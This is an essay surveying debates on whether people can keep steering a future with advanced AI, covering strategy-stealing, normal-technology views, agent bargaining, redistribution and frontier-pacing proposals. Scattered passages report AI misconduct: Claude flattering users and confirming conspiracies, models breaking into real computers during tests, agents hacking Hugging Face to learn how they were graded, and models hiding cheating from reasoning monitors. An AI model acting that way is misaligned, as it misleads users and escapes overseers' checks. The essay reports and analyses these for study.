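Even if people agree on who counts, they still have to decide how good a future to hope for. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse address this question in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. A future has half the value of the best one if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

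MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives, war has ended and nature has recovered. They argue that this society, which most people would accept at once, could still miss most of what was possible because of a flaw its inhabitants might not notice. For example, a hundred billion people might be far too few if more happy lives are better. The society might own huge numbers of digital minds and treat them acceptably when it could have treated them well. It may also pursue pleasure when achievement and friendship are what matter, or the other way round.

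One suggestion is to think of a future's value as many factors multiplied together. If five things matter and a society gets 80% of the way on each, it ends up with 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the value it could have had. If the factors were averaged, it would have 80%. The conclusion depends heavily on whether the factors are multiplied or averaged, and on how much weight a person gives to the number of good lives. Someone who thinks a hundred billion good lives are plenty will consider a highly valuable future much easier to achieve.

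Missing a narrow target also doesn't have to mean a bad future. A comment in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* points out that a future worth only a tiny fraction of the best one could still be vastly better than the world today. Technology could easily remain beneficial even if we never come close to using it in the best way.

### Would people aim at it?

People often hit narrow targets on purpose. Hardly any arrangement of metal can fly, but thousands of aircraft exist because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether most people would come to recognise what makes a future good and be willing to pursue it. They think this is unlikely.

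People now largely agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal. Two people who both want others to be healthier may disagree completely about what the health is for, and that disagreement will matter more once everybody is healthy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values could diverge as they do more, just as two hikers who set off from the same place in different directions are still close together after ten metres but could be far apart after 100 miles. AI advisers might help people reflect much more without bringing them to agreement.

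Wealth might make people more generous, since someone who already has every comfort gains little from another million dollars and may prefer to do good with it. But the evidence from the very rich isn't encouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would bring in $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. They also discuss Christiano's argument that patient people will come to control the future. They agree that patience is an advantage, but a patient person may be selfish or wrong, and the most important decisions might come long before that advantage has had time to build up.

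They put more hope in trade between people who disagree. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Deals like this need only a few people to care about the right thing, as long as they have something to offer. They work badly between groups that both want as much of the universe as they can get, because both want the same galaxies.

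Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture many of them unless an animal lover paid. If people sometimes carried out such threats, the harm could cancel much of the good that trade had done, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be, and these arguments have raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. The hopeful part of that estimate depends on power staying fairly widely spread. If only a few people held power, there might be nobody among them who cared enough about the right thing to bargain for it.

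## Could people keep steering with AI's help?

An AI that is better than any family at choosing heaters could choose one for the family. It could also test the air every minute, complain to the manufacturer and prepare a lawsuit. People would then still be selecting and correcting technology, with better help than ever, so technology's good record would remain decent evidence about its future.

Some people who expect this think that humans using AI will remain the most capable optimizers, so AI won't displace anyone. Others accept that AI will do most of the choosing and correcting, but expect it to act on people's behalf.

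### People and their tools

The philosopher Magnus Vinding criticized the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay point by point in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The essay had argued that an AI's objectives would very likely have nothing to do with ours. Vinding's main complaint is that people use "intelligence" to mean both cognitive skill and the ability to achieve goals, which depends on much more than cognitive skill. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People could then design better machines, but most engines and power stations already reach 15–40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more. Vinding also points out that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has slowed slightly.

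Vinding argues that the most capable optimizer has always been a whole civilization, including its machines and culture, and that AI makes that civilization more capable, as calculators did. Vinding rejects the premise that AI will outperform people because it compares AI with people working without their tools.

This is a good argument against expecting one brilliant machine to overpower everyone else overnight, but a weaker one for expecting people to keep steering. The limits on engines apply to whoever is in charge, so we can infer little from them about who that will be. A civilization can also become more capable while most of its members lose their say in it, much as a company can grow more productive by replacing its staff. And during the decades of slow growth that Vinding cites, computers did the arithmetic while people still did most of the other work.

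### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't imply that its effects are minor. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained it by using tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help.

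They also expect change to take decades. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines to benefit from it. Progress is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a car can't learn by crashing millions of times.

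As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. They prefer the methods engineers use for other dangerous machinery, such as regular audits, alarms that call a person when something looks odd, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system access only to what it needs. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either approve everything without really checking or lose out to a competitor with fewer checks, which Kulveit and colleagues also fear.

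They expect market forces to drive most of this, supported by regulation, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their best example is self-driving cars. The cautious Waymo leads the industry, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise shut down after safety failures. They admit that social media went differently. When a car hits someone, everyone can see whose car it was, but researchers still disagree about how much harm a news feed does, so companies have had less reason to fix it.

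The claim about people acting with AI's help is true almost by definition. Someone with a chess program can always play the move it suggests, so the pair need never do worse than the program alone. The essay itself says that in chess the person can hardly do better than defer. A person and an AI can therefore be the strongest team even when the person contributes nothing. Steering depends on whether the person's judgement still changes the outcome.

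Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks will turn out like chess. They predict, for instance, that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits how well anyone can do and people are already close to that limit. Forecasting tournaments can test the prediction about elections. In the pseudonymous essay *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually be able to do everything humans can, including managing other AI. That is roughly right for the dispute about jobs, but someone could accept that AI will do everything better than people and still expect it to work for them.

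### Does a slow change protect people?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think human and organizational change will set the pace. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. They are open to easing such bottlenecks, and want to know whether better simulation and different rules could speed up drug testing.

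They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. The results from 2026 mostly fit this. OpenAI's agents got much better at set research tasks during the year, but experts rejected both papers that agents wrote on open research questions. Correcting technology involves both kinds of task. Finding a gas leak has a clear answer, but deciding whether the leaks are bad enough to ban the heater doesn't. So it looks increasingly likely that AI will outperform people at finding the leak, but still uncertain that it will at deciding on the ban.

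A slow change would give people more time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, not when a laboratory develops it. This gives everyone from office managers to legislators a chance to intervene. They argue that this holds even for AI that can improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are external to it. For example, a hospital can refuse to give it access to patients, however capable it becomes.

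But gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, so a slow pace is a weak objection to it. The bottlenecks are also mostly people, such as the manager who wants to read the contract before signing. A firm whose managers slow everything down has a reason to train them, but also a reason to do without them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing a world of advanced AI and that they don't know what comes after it. If they are right, the handover is delayed by decades, but they haven't shown that it won't happen.

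Part of the disagreement is about what control means. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control of AI rarely define control. Suppose a company's staff can switch off the AI that runs its warehouses, but doing so would bankrupt the company within a week. An engineer might say the staff are in control because the switch works, though Wiener would probably have been less sure.

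### Copying the winning strategy

Even if people handed over nearly all their decisions, they might keep their influence if their own AI systems competed as well as anyone else's. This is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, cited earlier as a reason to think that kind agents can compete as hard as ruthless ones.

The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board and one of them must win. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, pretend to be the second player, and follow that strategy. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too. The players can't both win, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

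In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano applies a similar idea to the future. Suppose an AI with goals hostile to ours controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Suppose also that the people are split into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and an AI that can do whatever the hostile AI does. The hostile AI and the 99 groups are then in equal positions, so each should expect to end up with 1%, and people should expect to keep 99% between them. Christiano credits this argument to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor.

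People wouldn't need to know yet what they want from the distant future. Their AI could gather *flexible influence*, meaning things like money, computing power and allies that are useful for almost any purpose. People could decide later how to use it. Until then, the AI would only need to understand that people want to stay safe, stay in charge and keep their options open.

Staying in charge may slow people down, however. Someone who wants to understand what their AI is doing has to give it time to explain, and a rival that doesn't explain anything can move faster. Suppose that, because of such delays, people's resources grow by 25% a year while the hostile AI's grow by 30%. If people started with 99 times as much as the AI, they would keep the larger share for about 117 years. That is a long time to find a remedy, but people would eventually fall behind, so the assumption has to hold almost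 exactly to protect them for good.

The symmetry also protects each group only in proportion to what it starts with. A group with 1% can expect to keep 1%. Someone who owns nothing could copy the best strategy but would lack the means to carry it out.

### Would ordinary incentives be enough?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI and co-founded an AI start-up, thinks AI will probably serve people reasonably well without a special effort to make it do so. He argues that judging whether an action was good is usually easier than coming up with it, so people should be able to train an AI slightly smarter than themselves. That AI can then help them train the next, and so on. Barnett is encouraged that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, mostly behaved ethically. He finds it simpler to suppose that the training worked than that the model was only imitating ethics.

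His argument doesn't depend on every AI having good goals. He thinks no single AI is likely to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. An AI with strange goals would then do better to campaign for legal rights, get a job and buy what it wanted, as a person with strange goals might. Others would benefit from trading with it.

He also expects governments to regulate AI too much, because he thinks they overregulate most technologies. He finds it hard to name one that society regulates too little today. A reader suggested experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Leaded petrol was also regulated too little for about fifty years.

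The chain of helpers is the part that most needs evidence. OpenAI researchers tried something like it in 2023, using a small model to teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one. This helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task much closer to what Barnett has in mind. The experiment doesn't rule the idea out, because methods have improved since then and a real chain would include a lot of human checking.

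Like the argument from comparative advantage, the argument from trade doesn't show that people will be able to make a living. Barnett would also be content for AI systems with somewhat different values to gain some control over the future, as human children do. Someone who disagrees with him about that could accept all his predictions and still dislike the result.

### Agents that bargain

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, suggests a more active role for AI agents in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He suggests that agents could negotiate for their users over the harms people do to one another. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people would settle such conflicts efficiently by themselves.

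Suppose a data centre's fans keep 20 households awake. Quieter fans would cost the owner $300 a night, and each household would pay up to $20 a night for quiet. If each pays $16, the owner receives $320 and comes out $20 ahead, while each household pays $4 less than the quiet is worth to it. Today this deal would hardly ever happen, because somebody would have to knock on 20 doors, work out who was exaggerating, collect the money and enforce the agreement, but 20 AI agents might do all of that quickly.

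If this worked, people could correct errors faster and more locally, without waiting for a regulator to notice the noise. The corrections would also take account of how much each household minded it. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has published a programme thesis by Obadia (2026), which imagines AI agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and check agreements for their users.

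The hope depends on agents serving their users, and there are commercial reasons to doubt that they will. An agent that a shop provides for free may steer its user towards that shop's products. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may also reflect. *The Coasean Singularity?* observes that users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save, so they may not resist much. Someone who hates comparing insurance policies, for example, may happily accept a slightly worse one to avoid the work.

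Agents also have to learn what their users want. It is much harder to describe one's taste in living rooms than to fill in a form requesting a builder for under $10,000. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* argues that language models are good at learning such preferences because they can turn a rambling description into something a matching system can use. It also warns that large numbers of negotiating agents create new coordination problems.

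### A loyal agent with nothing to offer

Suppose all of that goes well, and each household's agent is completely loyal and knows exactly how much its user hates the noise. Then AI takes over most paid work, the households' incomes fall, and each can spare only $10 a night. Together they can offer $200, but quiet fans cost $300, so there is no deal and the noise still keeps them awake. Their agents have made no mistakes, but can only tell them that they can no longer afford a quiet night.

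The result changes if the law gives the households a right to quiet. The owner must then either buy the quieter fans or pay all 20 households to put up with the noise. If the households are poor enough to accept $13 each, they still don't sleep, but together they get $260 a night instead of nothing. People with little income can therefore bargain with rights or votes instead. But somebody has to grant those rights and keep enforcing them against owners who would save money without them, which requires a government that still answers to people with little money.

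In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, which also published Krier's essay, a reader warns that richer people may have better agents, which could outwit other people's agents or the system that handles the payments. People already differ in negotiating skill, but the gap between the best and worst AI agents could be much wider.

This is a serious weakness in steering through loyal AI, because better alignment doesn't help with it. Loyalty makes an agent pursue its user's interests, and understanding the user well helps it pursue the right ones, but neither gives anyone else a reason to agree to what it asks. Christiano's argument assumes that people start with 99% of resources, and Krier's works only if people have money or rights. Both could work quite well if ownership were widely spread before human work lost its value.

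### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what happens when people rely on an AI assistant for personal decisions. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two researchers had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages.

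They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, or their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. In their example, someone must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, talk them out of caring about forests, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their real view.

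Losing a skill isn't disempowerment by itself, and neither is asking for advice. A sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars still gets where they want to go. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as when an assistant confirms a delusion or a user hands it one moral judgement after another.

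Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300, and those with severe potential to distort value judgements or actions were even less common. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

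The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found users adopting a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret something don't go back and tell the assistant. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day.

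In the most common pattern, users looked for approval, Claude supplied it, and the users seldom pushed back. In some conversations Claude confirmed that the user was the victim of an elaborate conspiracy, and in others it declared the user's partner toxic and told the user to leave.

### What people rate highly

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards more personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Researchers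 can't tell from this data how much each of these contributed.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. The ratings fell below average when users regretted what they had done, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. Users who regret an action know they made a mistake and can report it, but someone who has accepted a false belief doesn't know anything is wrong.

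This makes it harder for an AI to learn its user's real interests. A company that trained its models only on such ratings would teach them to flatter people, as OpenAI briefly did with GPT-4o. Companies also use other methods. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. They had it score answers to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common such replies were. The training had removed the users' taste for flattery, but it had not taught the model to clearly favor answers that avoided disempowering people.

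The study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation by itself, so it can't show whether people grow more dependent over months. Users who leave ratings aren't typical. The study also has no human comparison. People get advice to leave their partners from friends, horoscopes and self-help books too, and nobody knows whether Claude gives it more often or with worse results. The study doesn't measure influence over the economy or government either. It does show that people sometimes hand over judgements they would need to make themselves to direct an AI well, and that many of them like doing so.

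### How reliably models do what people intend

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten is hard to leave unsupervised if nobody can tell which attempt will fail. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

Developers have also reported larger failures. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the behaviour misaligned, finding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued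 their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done in these four cases.

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale. Hundreds of its agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was being graded (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*).

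These incidents are a poor guide to everyday use, because developers were testing how well the models could attack computers. But they show that an agent can fail the people it works for without having its own ambitions. The agents in both companies' tests were trying to complete their assigned task, but in ways nobody wanted. An agent that hacked a rival bidder to get its user a better price on a sofa would be doing much the same thing.

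Security specialists mostly blamed the Hugging Face break-in on the companies' neglect of basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers blamed the models. Kapoor and Narayanan think both are partly right. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but that companies will need to invest in better ones to control more capable agents. They also think the incident supports their view that problems will be noticed early, because the agents were bad at covering their tracks and the public found out while the harm was still small.

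They changed their minds about several things, however. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In their 2025 essay, they expected market forces to provide most of the control over AI. They now want laws that make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how those companies are run.

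## What would deliberate steering require, and could it work?

The liability laws that Kapoor and Narayanan now favour would discourage a company from releasing an agent that hacks into other firms' computers, but they wouldn't help someone whose work had lost its value. Lost income, lost political leverage, failing error correction and runaway competition need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

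### Replacing lost wages

If nearly all income comes from owning machines, the direct remedy is for everyone to own some of them. Alaska has run a small version of this since 1982. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays almost every resident the same yearly dividend, in recent decades usually between $1,000 and $2,000. For AI, a government could buy shares in the companies that own the models and data centres, or require them to issue new shares to a public fund.

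In the earlier example, owners ended up with 1,900 units of goods a year and workers with 100. A public fund that held a tenth of all capital would pay out 190 units a year, nearly tripling what the workers had. To restore their old share of income, the fund would have to hold well over half of all capital. Either taxpayers would pay for the shares or existing shareholders would give up part of their companies, and both are probably easier to arrange while most voters still earn wages.

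Broad ownership doesn't always last. In 1992 Russia began giving almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A fund whose shares nobody can sell avoids this, but its managers control a huge block of votes in every large company. The fund's dividend also depends on politicians. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half in 2016, when oil revenue was low, and the state's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so.

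Governments could tax the use of AI instead. Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*, under which AI companies would pay a percentage of what they charge for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries with no AI companies of their own would get revenue too. Companies would also gain less from moving their profits to a tax haven.

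The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report them. If it couldn't verify the count from outside the model, it would charge a standard rate based on average use. If that failed too, it would inspect the model's inner workings. The plan is weakest when one company both makes the model and owns the cloud, because that company would be auditing itself. People who download a model and run it on their own machines don't buy tokens from anyone. Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

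The largest gap is the deliberate exemption for businesses that use AI to make something else. The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced 5,000 clerks with AI would therefore owe no token tax on its AI use, although the clerks had paid income tax. The tax might raise money, but it would do little to remove the incentive to replace people, and removing that incentive is one of the main reasons for taxing automation. A government that came to depend on the revenue would also have the same problem as an oil state.

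### Rights fixed in advance

People who depend on a dividend need some way to stop a government from cancelling it. Legislatures and voters could write decision rights into constitutions now, while governments still need people. A constitution might require a referendum before anyone cuts the dividend, or a human officer's consent before police machines use force.

Permanent rules would be rigid, and people would be writing them for a technology they don't yet understand. Emergencies are also a bad time to write permanent rules, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects governments to make much of their AI policy in a rush, as one emergency overlaps with the next (Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*).

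Rights can also outlive the power that backed them. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. After federal troops left the South, states there evaded the amendment and kept most of their Black citizens from voting for most of the following century. Congress still relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965. But it took a mass movement to make Congress act, and boycotts and marches work better when other people need those taking part.

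A right is probably stronger if officials' powers expire unless the people renew them. From 1689, the English crown could legally enforce army discipline in peacetime only under an act that Parliament renewed, usually every year, so no monarch could do without Parliament for long. Permission to use automated policing could expire in the same way. This works only if the people who run the machines would switch them off when the permission expired.

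### Room to correct mistakes

Companies can make errors easier to correct by releasing a system to a few users first, watching what it does and keeping the old way of working available. A hospital that let AI schedule its operations could keep training people to schedule them, and run without the AI one day a year to check that they still can. But it would be paying for skills it rarely used, which a competitor might choose not to do.

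Delay can also do harm, and it does little good unless people use the time to look for faults. Suppose an AI-designed drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and a trial would hold it back for six months. About 5,000 people would die who could have been saved. If there is a 2% chance that the drug has a hidden fault that would kill a million people, the expected loss is 20,000 lives, so the trial is worthwhile only if it has at least a one-in-four chance of finding the fault if it exists.

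Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. Monitoring can stop working, however, if companies train their models by penalising what it detects. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Some faults will get past every check, which is one reason Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasise societal resilience.

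### Agreements between competitors

A company or country that slows down alone may simply lose to one that doesn't. A binding agreement can remove that penalty, as the Montreal Protocol did for makers of CFCs, provided that each side can tell whether the others are complying. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, by contrast, inspectors visited each other's bases, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. (It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.)

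Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles but easier than limits on germ weapons. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but a finished model fits on a few disks, and an inspector can't see a better training method from outside. The United States and China would both have to take part, accept inspectors and put up with slower progress. Amodei wants the two countries to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to advanced chips. Each aim makes sense by itself, but China may be reluctant to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep it behind.

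### The pacing proposals of late 2026

The leading companies have started to discuss such limits among themselves. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI's abilities so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord later that month on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

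Amodei followed this in November with an outline for legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and people would lose AI's benefits.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model reads text it hasn't seen before and gives a probability to every possible next token. Then:

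loss = average of −ln (probability given to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. This means the typical (geometric average) probability that models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in ability, and as Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

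Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the broader proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes the next limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. They also report that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

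Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea of a moving limit, since a speed limit that rises as roads improve still slows traffic down. But it is a fair criticism of the current version, which sets no specific limit.

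Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks perplexity has three faults as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss misses what a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.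 A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress of those years.

Companies could also make their scores worse on purpose. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does appear in text (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). More subtly, a company could shift a fifth of the model's probability onto nonsense tokens. This multiplies the probability of every correct token by 0.8, which adds 0.22 to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score 0.98, about the same as GPT-3.5, and the company could reverse the change at any time.

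Kaplan also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan therefore suggests also tracking models' overall ability after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

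A cap on perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared downloadable reasoning models with equal perplexity. Their ability improved about half as fast as that of the best downloadable reasoning models overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It may not be, particularly if a cap led those companies to spend heavily on everything it didn't cover.

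Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favour the limit on balance if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think auditors would catch crude cheating and that companies could improve the standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods they couldn't yet use, and that AI's abilities could jump if the limit loosened or someone stole the methods. They would prefer to limit that research too, though compliance would be much harder to check.

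Some critics see self-interest in calls for pacing. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks pacing protects the leading companies from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slowing it. A cap on ability would be an odd way to protect the leader, because it has to stop while its rivals catch up. Expensive audits would protect it better, since a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. Karpf's question about who should set the pace is harder to answer. For now, each company measures perplexity on its own code, so outsiders can't compare the scores.

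In an interview with *MIT Technology Review* published on 7 December, Pachocki repeated the call for a limit, saying, "We must establish a stopping point." No agreement had followed by then. Even a good agreement would help mainly with correction and competition. A company could obey every limit and still sell AI that replaced most office workers.

### Protective technology first

People might also steer by changing the order in which inventions arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. It doesn't require anyone to give up a technology permanently. A vaccine is worth far more if it arrives five years before a new disease than five years after, even if the vaccine and the disease were both bound to appear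 eventually.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants governments, companies and donors to push hard for technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters against disease, software that is hard to hack and tools for checking claims. He hopes that people who can protect themselves will have less need for a powerful authority. This would be one of Assadi's ways out of an evolutionary future.

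Renewable energy is an encouraging case. For decades solar power couldn't compete with coal, but governments subsidised it because they disliked coal's side effects, and now it can. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, calls this one of the most profound examples of differential development in history. But the effort cost a great deal of public money and took about half a century. Governments could also tell fairly easily which technology to back, because the harm from coal was already visible.

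It is much harder to know in advance whether a technology will protect people. CFCs began as a protective technology, replacing refrigerator gases that poisoned people or caught fire. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI from human judgements, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used that approach to make ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found critical weaknesses in some of the internet's core software. That ability can help defenders repair the software or attackers break in, so whether it protects people depends on who gets it first and how quickly everyone installs the repairs.

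Some inventions, such as air filters, are easier to judge because they are hard to use as weapons. Funding them is probably a good idea, but it isn't a complete answer, because AI is useful for almost everything and can't be classed as purely defensive or offensive.

### Is steering impossible?

Mechanize, a start-up that Barnett co-founded, aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), it argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, which is a strong form of technological determinism. Its evidence includes the Aztecs and the Spanish, who developed separately for more than 10,000 years and both ended up with irrigation, currency, grid-plan cities and professional armies.

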